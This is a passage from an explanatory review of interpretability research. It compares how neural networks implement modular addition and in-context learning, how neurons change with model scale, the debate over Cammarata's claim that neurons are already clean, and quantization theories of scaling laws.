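The extra factor in the pizza score makes the network less certain when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacing. With only one circle left, the network was right 32.8% of the time, and with three it was right 91.4% of the time. The clock network needed three circles to reach 100%.

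Because of this weakness, the researchers could tell the methods apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs. When they isolated single circles in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily. Changing the strength of the attention or the width of the network could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others used methods more complicated than either.

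So two models with equal scores may have different mechanisms, and a weaker model may have more than one way to catch up. A researcher who compared only how the two networks represent numbers would have found circles in both and might have concluded that they work the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single algorithm describes such networks at a more abstract level. If so, the clock and the pizza would be two versions of it, but a researcher would still need to know which version a network uses before repairing or transplanting part of it.

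### Induction heads

Modular addition is an artificial task, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in-context learning, which language models do with ordinary text. The more of a text they have already read, the better they predict what comes next. The researchers measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

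They suspected that it came mostly from induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction. This usually takes two attention heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions with that record and copies the token there. A standard one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head needs the output of the earlier head.

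Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training at Anthropic. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the difference in loss between the early and late positions grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads would cause. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

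Induction heads and in-context learning may share a cause that makes them develop at the same time, without either producing the other. Perhaps the model is first learning to combine its layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design of some models so that each head could search by a mixture of a token and the one before it. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The researchers also ablated heads individually. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, ablation showed that induction heads contributed, but gave weaker evidence that they accounted for most in-context learning.

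Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Their evidence for those models was the same pattern of timing and some striking examples, including a head that could copy random sequences and also matched words across English, French and German. Later work has extended the causal evidence to models somewhat larger than the ones they ablated. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on learning patterns in invented sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while ablating an equal number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Either it had another way of doing part of the task or the ablation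 missed some of the heads involved. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much induction heads contribute to predicting ordinary text.

### Circuits small enough to read

Most trained networks are so densely connected that researchers can't trace a computation weight by weight. The sparse circuits that Leo Gao cites as progress in his essay come from networks trained to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

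They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze every other part of the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss. When they instead ablated only the circuit, the model failed at the task.

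One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The model uses that value to choose the closing mark. Researchers needed about a day to interpret a circuit like this. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* contrasts this circuit with a well-known one from 2022 for a behaviour of similar complexity, which contained over two dozen entire attention heads and still left the MLPs unexplained.

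A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on a nested list if it was long enough, because the extra tokens would dilute the average. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make the model write two brackets where one was right. Both predictions were correct. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced.

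The same approach may help explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

But these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Gao and colleagues do not expect to build or fully interpret leading models this way. They have tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one by translating between their activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

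### Where full understanding stops

A circuit can be easy to follow and still leave part of a model's performance unexplained. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC, which is separate from ARC Prize), is a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters meant to expose this problem. ARC wants an explanation to derive a model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on examples. It also counts, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation has to check. For full understanding, that number should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied. This limit is meant to prevent a researcher from "explaining" a model by listing what it does in every case.

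ARC's most-studied networks read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The simplest reads two numbers, so it picks the smaller. It has ten parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000. For some inputs, it is reliable only if two quantities computed from its weights are equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC used that mismatch to calculate an error rate almost identical to the measured one. ARC then built a network by hand with the same design, using only weights of 1 and −1. Its two quantities are exactly equal, and it never makes a mistake. The mismatch therefore explains the whole difference in ability between the two networks, although that difference is tiny.

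ARC believes that it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but it has not managed this for one with 432. The larger network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. They keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the inputs. ARC built an even larger network by hand on this principle, and it is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons in the 432-parameter network have denser connections, and ARC can't derive the 95.3% accuracy from the weights. Keane, who responded to ARC's post with his own analysis, concluded that more was going on than he understood.

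The modular-addition network has over 200,000 parameters, hundreds of times as many as the one ARC could not fully explain. It is easier to explain because its computation is regular and because Nanda and colleagues set a looser standard. Their formula closely reproduces the network's scores, but they did not have to account for every remaining error.

### The case for studying a model's history

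In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers who examine a finished model can learn how it works but not why it works that way. She compares interpretability to evolutionary biology, where an organism makes sense only in light of its ancestry. Researchers need to know why a model works as it does, she says, to predict what it will do in future.

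Saphra warns that a prominent structure may be a leftover that the network doesn't need. In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, but when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved. Ablating a neuron in the finished network doesn't show whether its supposed job matters, because the resulting damage may be unrelated to that job. She looks instead for structures that arise along with the abilities they are meant to explain. In one type of language model, the model began to improve at difficult points of grammar immediately after a certain internal structure formed.

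The pizza networks seem to contain leftovers of this kind. Zhong and colleagues found three circles that almost entirely determined the network's answers, and three more that were clearly visible in how it represented numbers but hardly affected its answers. They suspect that the extra circles formed early to compensate for the weaknesses of the main three, then fell out of use as weight decay pruned the network.

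Saphra's argument holds better for some questions than for others. Nanda and colleagues worked out the circular method from the finished network, and needed its training history only to explain why the ability appeared when it did. That explanation is still incomplete. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) noted that researchers could describe the clock and the pizza much better than they could describe how training produces them. Saphra uses random differences between training runs to check whether a structure and an ability really occur together, but developers hardly ever release several runs of the same large model, which also makes progress difficult.

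### Scores on the four tests

| Case | Locate | Remove | Add | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Induction heads in small models without MLPs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Weight-sparse circuits | In one model at a time | Yes | No | Partly |
| AlgZoo, 10 parameters | Yes | Not tested | Yes, by rebuilding | Yes, for its error rate |
| AlgZoo, 432 parameters | Partly | Not tested | Partly, by rebuilding | No |

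Modular addition falls slightly short of the removal criterion because removing the five frequencies does not restore the earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint could still answer its training sums from memory. The finished network has lost those memorised answers, so without the five frequencies it fails even on its training sums.

The two checkpoint cases fall furthest short on the test of adding the mechanism to the weaker model. In their main experiments, Nanda and colleagues isolate or remove the circular method, but do not insert it into a network that has only memorised its training data. Olsson and colleagues enabled one-layer models to form induction heads, but the models still had to learn them through training.

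These explanations are also limited in what they can predict. Restricted loss revealed the new ability before the test scores did, but computing it requires the five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen. The bracket circuit led to correct predictions about other models, but these concerned a weakness the models share, not a difference in ability between them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, come closer to predicting when an ability will appear. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes that time about four times as long.

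## What changes inside models as they get larger?

Developers often release a family of models that differ mainly in size. The Pythia models, for example, all trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens, so if a larger one predicts text better, extra data can't be the reason. The larger model has more neurons. It might use them to do what the smaller model does in finer detail, as when a model that recognises cars starts to tell sports cars from vans, or to compute things that the smaller model doesn't compute at all.

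To compare models of different sizes, researchers need something they can find in both, but a neuron in a small model has no fixed counterpart in a large one. One solution is to look for neurons that recur in models that different people trained separately, and to see how those neurons change with model size.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Rosetta neuron" for a neuron that responds to the same inputs as a neuron in another model, even though the two models started from different random weights and may differ in design and training data. The researchers considered only neurons in the MLPs.

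To find the pairs in two language models, they ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through both models and recorded the activation of every neuron at every position. They then compared each neuron *u* in one model with each neuron *v* in the other by computing a correlation:

sim(*u*, *v*) = average over positions *t* of [(*u*ₜ − μᵤ)/σᵤ] · [(*v*ₜ − μᵥ)/σᵥ]

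Here *u*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the two activations at position *t*, μ is a neuron's average activation, and σ is its standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two neurons always rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two neurons count as a match only if each is the other's closest counterpart.

This rule sets no minimum correlation, so the number of matches might grow with size simply because larger models have more neurons. To check this, Dravid and colleagues applied the procedure to untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size. The growth also disappeared in trained models when the researchers misaligned the inputs, so that the two models' responses no longer corresponded to the same text.

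The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. For each comparison, the researchers took two models of similar size from different families. The number of Rosetta neurons, *R*, closely followed the formula

*R* = *cx*^α

where *x* is the average number of neurons in the two models and *c* is a constant that depends on the families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If it were 1, Rosetta neurons would make up the same share of a model at every size. At 0.5 to 0.7, a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The models in the study ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. Over that range, the formula implies 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons among 50 times as many neurons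 in total.

Image models gave almost the same result. Dravid and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures with one type of model and showed them to another type, then matched neurons between the two. The models that analysed the pictures had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters and were trained in very different ways. Some learned to match pictures with captions, for example, and others to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The exponents were again between about 0.5 and 0.7. The pattern also held when the researchers counted only neurons that recurred in more than two families.

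### Sharper neurons for rarer subjects

Rosetta neurons also become more selective as models grow. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured this by comparing the weights that carry a neuron's output with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. A selective neuron strongly affects the model's scores for a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. They measured selectivity with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far from all the others. In the Pythia family, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons, while for all other neurons it fell slightly and stayed near zero.

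For image models, Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated a neuron most and asked whether the neuron was responding to a single visual feature. They did this for 500 Rosetta neurons and 500 others in each size of OpenCLIP model. As the models got larger, the proportion of neurons with a single feature rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. Both measures are rough, and the researchers advise using them to see trends across many neurons, not to judge individual ones.

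The subjects that Rosetta neurons respond to also change as models get larger. For each Pythia model, the researchers collected the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron and sorted them into code, mathematics, formal or scientific writing, general prose and conversation. In larger models, more of these passages were code and mathematics, relative to how common those are in the Pile, and fewer were general prose and conversation, although the larger models had not seen any more code than the smaller ones. Neurons without a partner did not show this shift.

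One neuron in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript. It is a Rosetta neuron, meaning it has a partner in another model that responds to similar text. To test how selective it is, researchers used it to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages. They ranked the pieces of code by how strongly they activated the neuron and kept the top 16 million tokens, which is about how much JavaScript the collection contains. The selection's F1 score, which would be 1 if it included all the JavaScript and nothing else, was 0.98. Another JavaScript neuron, which had no such partner, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection.

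They then trained an older model, GPT-2, on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Code used for the extra training | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|
| None | 6.73 |
| Random selection | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the neuron without a partner | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the Rosetta neuron | 3.02 |
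| All true JavaScript | 3.01 |

GPT-2 improved because it trained on code selected using a neuron in Pythia. The neuron itself was not added to GPT-2, so the experiment shows how precisely the neuron detects JavaScript, but not how much it helps Pythia write JavaScript.

### A theory of which features get their own neuron

Dravid and colleagues explain these trends with a simple mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one reduces the loss, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank *r* is proportional to *r*^−β, with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score, *s*, which is high if some neuron responds almost only to that feature and zero if the feature appears only in mixtures.

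The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance multiplied by log(1 + *s*), so making a muddled feature clearer is worth more than polishing one that is already clear. The sum of all the scores can't exceed a budget proportional to *N*, the number of neurons. The best way to spend that budget is

*s* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for features ranked above *r*₀, and *s* = 0 for the rest

where the cut-off *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). The number of features isolated well enough to produce matching neurons in different models grows at the same rate. An exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 in the measurements therefore corresponds to a β between about 2 and 1.4.

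Suppose β is 2 and the cut-off is at rank 100. The feature at rank 20 has an isolation score of 24, and the one at rank 120 scores zero. If the model has four times as many neurons, the cut-off moves to about rank 200. The feature at rank 20 then scores 99, and the one at rank 120 scores about 1.8. So features that already had their own neurons become more isolated, and some less important ones get a neuron for the first time. Code and mathematics are rarer than ordinary prose, which may be why neurons for them appear mainly in larger models.

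In the theory, a feature with a score of zero can still be present in the smaller of two models, mixed into neurons that also carry other features. A JavaScript neuron that exists only in the larger model is therefore weak evidence that the smaller one can't represent JavaScript, since the larger model may have the same feature with less interference. To find out whether the smaller model can represent JavaScript, researchers would have to train a probe on all of its activations.

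The theory correctly predicted that Rosetta neurons would become more selective with size and that other neurons would not. But it assumes both the limited budget and the way importance falls with rank, and Dravid and colleagues have not shown that training leads to the allocation it describes. It also assumes superposition, an idea that one of the researchers who first proposed it now thinks was largely a mistake. Whether less interference also explains why larger models make fewer errors is a separate question.

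### One car neuron becomes many

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that the neurons of a trained network are mostly understandable as they are, so researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder to untangle them first. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google developed in 2014. Early interpretability researchers studied it closely but could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses each one to represent several features. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the model's design that later designs happened to fix. When he retrained the model with those fixes, without making it larger or changing its training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer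 became easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range in size. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest versions should have had the most of it. He reports that every version was broadly understandable and that neurons in the small ones stood for broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for many specific cars.

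This is the clearest example so far of a larger model representing the same thing in finer detail. It could help explain a gap in ability, since a network with one general car neuron might be less able to tell two types of car apart. But a small network could still distinguish them by combining its car neuron with others, such as neurons that respond to an open roof or large wheels. To show that the division matters, researchers would have to compare how well the smaller and larger networks tell those types of car apart, then interfere with the specific neurons.

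When a small model has no room for some features, Dravid and colleagues expect it to keep many of them in mixtures, while Cammarata expects it to merge them into a broader concept. If Dravid and colleagues are right, a good probe should find separate representations of at least some kinds of car in the small model, whereas if Cammarata is right, there are none to find.

### Cats, cars and the letter V

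The best-known evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had looked at the pictures that activated it hundreds of times before he asked what they might have in common and saw a V shape, which both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle can form. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it.

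People can find a common theme in almost any two things after the fact, so the overlap between cats and cars alone would prove little. The pool table and the bullet train are better evidence because they follow from "V shapes", but nobody would expect them from "cats and cars". But this explanation does not make the original description false. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

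The other famous case was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. Naomi Saphra makes the same point about studying a model's history, but here the history makes a neuron look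 more orderly instead of less important.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes limited to a few neurons and had already reported clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. The essay's new claim is that neurons usually have a single main meaning.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

To test that claim in a modern language model, Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. He counted "neuron poles" rather than neurons. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that does one job when positive and a different one when negative counts as two single-job poles rather than one neuron with two jobs. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood.

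The percentages also depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the auditor examines. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but it also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and about steam engines, which could count as the same subject or as separate ones. The software can also make neurons look messier than they are. It reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often activating because the next word was likely to be "boat".

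Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and warns against relying on a single score, though he included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without a rough number. In small samples he studied more closely, he judged from strong activations that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, gave similar results, and that a technical companion paper will give the details. That paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, and no later report announces it. Until it appears, other researchers can't check how he chose the neurons or what he counted as a single job for a neuron.

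He also claims that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. For example, one neuron in a language model tracks the righteousness a person feels when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. His claim agrees with what Dravid and colleagues found for Rosetta neurons, but not with what they found for other neurons.

### From 1.7% to 70%

The most widely repeated comparison in the debate is about GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

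The network is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from how people looked and what they counted. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes the earlier project, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in the model and also scored the explanations. A neuron with a clear meaning would fail if GPT-4 described it badly. For the new figure, Cammarata judged whether neurons have one main meaning, with the help of much better AI tools. He may be right about many neurons that GPT-4 got wrong, but he is also answering an easier question, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if no short description predicts when it will be active.

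Different judges or a stricter definition could change a figure of 70% much more than the small sample would. With 500 neurons chosen at random, chance would typically shift it by no more than about four percentage points.

People have also compared the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, but those figures come from different models as well as different methods. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that this was never a like-for-like jump. The 70% and 90% figures also don't show that neurons become clearer as models grow. Qwen3-32B is about twenty times as large as GPT-2 XL, but it is also several years newer and has a different design and different training data. In addition, one figure is a percentage of neurons and the other is a percentage of poles. A fair test would apply the same rules to models of every size in one family.

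### How other researchers replied

The first people to respond to the essay described it as anything from a major moment in scientific history to fine. IBTimes UK reported that Nanda, at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings.

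Cammarata partly anticipates this complaint by arguing that a neuron with two or three related meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network presumably treats them as similar. He thinks the number of meanings matters less than why they share a neuron. Under superposition, a neuron's other meanings could be almost anything, whereas under recursive generalisation they should be closely related, and a researcher should be able to trace them back through training. His strongest cases are apparent exceptions that turned out to fit. For example, one neuron in a leading language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained words with "pr".

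This answers the charge that the mixtures are arbitrary better than it answers Nanda's complaint about the definition. If related meanings always count as one, a neuron fails the test only when nobody can think of a relation, and a clever enough observer usually can. Researchers could settle whether the meanings are related by testing whether judges who don't know which examples came from the same neuron group one neuron's examples more reliably than examples mixed from several.

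Nanda has a second worry, which is that even if researchers make sense of some of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it is active together with another neuron. (How far knowledge of the parts adds up to knowledge of the whole is a larger question.)

Leo Gao and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, also responded, but reports of their views contain little detail and no argument that Cammarata could answer. A commenter quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who regard the essay as merely fine. IBTimes UK describes Yudkowsky as the sharpest sceptic and says he answered with a parable instead of accepting the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz reads him as having become very slightly less pessimistic.

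Some of the essay's admirers were also cautious. Dean Ball had called the day it was published possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning, but he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about his finding and wrong about what it means.

### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Dravid and colleagues report that neurons without partners form a growing share of larger models and remain poorly selective. Cammarata reports that nearly all the neurons he examined in large models have one main function. The two reports are unlikely to both be right if they define selectivity the same way.

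These results probably don't show that neurons without a partner in another model mix unrelated features. In the image models, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether 20 pictures showed a single coherent feature. A judge shown cats, cars and pool tables might well say no, just as human researchers did for years before someone noticed the V. In the language models, they measured which tokens a neuron makes more likely. A neuron that recognises one situation precisely but affects many tokens a little would score badly. A neuron may also lack a partner for reasons unrelated to mixing. If one model divides cars by shape and another by age, each may have clear car neurons that match nothing in the other.

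Dravid and colleagues' trend with size is better supported than Cammarata's trend for language models, because they applied the same measure at every size, while his figures come from separate audits of very different models. This holds even if their measure labels some understandable neurons as mixed. Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from his image models, which he trained himself across the full range of sizes.

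### Circuits and representations that stay the same

Earlier research had looked for what stays the same as models get larger. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for a few simple tasks in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to answer "Mary". Models of different sizes acquired such abilities after seeing about the same number of tokens. The attention heads that did a given job sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used similar algorithms but tended to use more components to carry them out.

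Later results mostly fit this picture, but they don't extend it to the largest models. The small arithmetic models that Quirke and colleagues studied also used the same algorithm, but with different attention heads. In the experiment on patterns in invented sequences, only the largest model could still do part of the task without its induction heads, so larger models may keep the circuit that smaller models use and add other ways of doing the same task.

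These studies can compare circuits only on tasks that the smaller models can already do, so they can't reveal what a larger model does on tasks where the smaller one fails. They show that on shared tasks the larger model often uses the same method as the smaller one, which lets researchers look elsewhere for the cause of the difference in capability.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. The researchers gave different models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and compared which inputs each model placed close together. For example, an image model might place pictures of a beach and a harbour close together, and a language model might do the same with their captions. The groupings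 of more capable language models matched those of image models more closely, although even the best match was far from complete.

Dravid and colleagues cite this work as part of the growing evidence that separately trained models develop similar structure, but their own results show that the similarity need not extend to single neurons. As models get larger, the number of shared neurons rises but the proportion falls. Both findings can hold because matching individual neurons is a much stricter requirement than representing the same inputs as similar. Two models can both represent beaches and harbours as similar, for example, while spreading that information across their neurons in entirely different ways.

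If the hypothesis is right, a stronger model differs from a weaker one partly in being closer to the shared representation. This would describe the capability gap only in very general terms. The measurements also don't establish whether greater capability makes models' representations more similar, or whether whatever makes them similar also makes the models more capable.

### Many changes at once

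As a model grows, it gains Rosetta neurons, those neurons become more selective, more of them respond to code and mathematics, and its categories may become finer. Its performance usually improves too, so each of these changes would accompany better performance whether or not it caused the improvement. The studies identify differences between small and large models, but none shows which difference produces a capability gap.

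Ablation could narrow the possibilities. Researchers could switch off the code neurons that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia has and a smaller Pythia lacks, then see whether the larger model falls to the smaller one's level on code but stays as good at everything else. They could do the same with Cammarata's specific car neurons and check whether the network still recognises cars but confuses one type with another. As a control, they would have to ablate equally active neurons that respond to something else.

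Adding the neurons to the smaller model would be harder, because that model may not compute the activations they take as input. The trends are more promising for prediction. Someone could use the fitted curve to estimate how many Rosetta neurons a new, larger pair of models will share, but not which tasks either model will be able to do.

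## Can these internal changes explain why larger models make fewer errors?

Several theories try to derive scaling laws from what a model contains, and they disagree about where a small model's extra errors come from. The model may lack skills that a larger one has, it may represent the same features with more interference, or it may keep forgetting rare tasks that it has begun to learn. The theories mostly concern excess loss, which is the loss above the level a perfect model would reach. (Even a perfect model couldn't know for certain which word a writer will choose next.)

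### Skills in order of usefulness

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a routine such as continuing a numbered list, and a model either has it or doesn't. Models first learn the quanta they need most often, so a larger model has all the quanta of a smaller one plus some that are needed less often.

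They also assume that the need for quanta follows a power law. If *p*ₖ is the share of predictions that need the *k*-th quantum, then

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(1+*a*)

for some positive number *a*. In the simplest version, each prediction needs only one quantum, and every missing quantum costs the same amount of loss whenever a prediction needs it. The excess loss of a model with the first *n* quanta then depends only on how often text calls for the others:

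excess loss ∝ sum of *k*^−(1+*a*) over all *k* > *n* ≈ *n*^−*a*/*a*

If *a* is 0.1, a model with ten times as many quanta has 10^−0.1, or about 79%, as much excess loss. Halving the excess loss requires 2^10, or 1,024, times as many quanta. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, these figures apply to model size too.

The amount of training data can also limit how many quanta a model learns. Suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum. Of *D* training examples, about *Dp*ₖ involve the *k*-th quantum, so the number of quanta the model can learn grows as *D*^(1/(1+*a*)). The excess loss then falls as *D*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)), so ten times as much data reduces it to about 81% of its earlier value. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula. Training repeatedly on the same text supplies no new rare skills, so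 the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. Each input identified a puzzle and contained 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd. The three bits differed from puzzle to puzzle, and some puzzles came up much more often than others, following a power law with *a* = 0.4. On any one puzzle, the loss stayed high until the network or its training set reached a certain size, then dropped. Averaged over all 500 puzzles, the loss fell along a smooth power law. A smooth scaling law can therefore be the average of many sudden gains, although the researchers had built these puzzles to fit their assumptions.

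### The search for quanta in a language model

The theory fits real text less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta, as most inherited traits depend on several genes. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

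They also looked for quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a model had predicted confidently and correctly, and for each one computed the gradient, the change to the weights that would improve the prediction most quickly. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that predictions that use the same part of the model should depend on the same weights. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers.

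The sizes of the groups should follow the same power law as the quanta. The loss of the six smaller Pythia models fell as size^−0.083, so the expected exponent was 1.083. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the researchers call this rough agreement. But the uncertainty is larger than *a*, which is only 0.083. An exponent between 1.04 and 1.44 would mean that ten times as many quanta leave anywhere from 91% to 36% of the excess loss, so the test could hardly have failed. The method also takes a lot of computation, and the researchers applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. The groups give examples of what that model can do but don't show how it does it.

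### Interference as a source of error

A small model might instead represent the same features as a larger one, but less clearly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes this explanation. The explanation depends on superposition, so the doubts about superposition apply to it too.

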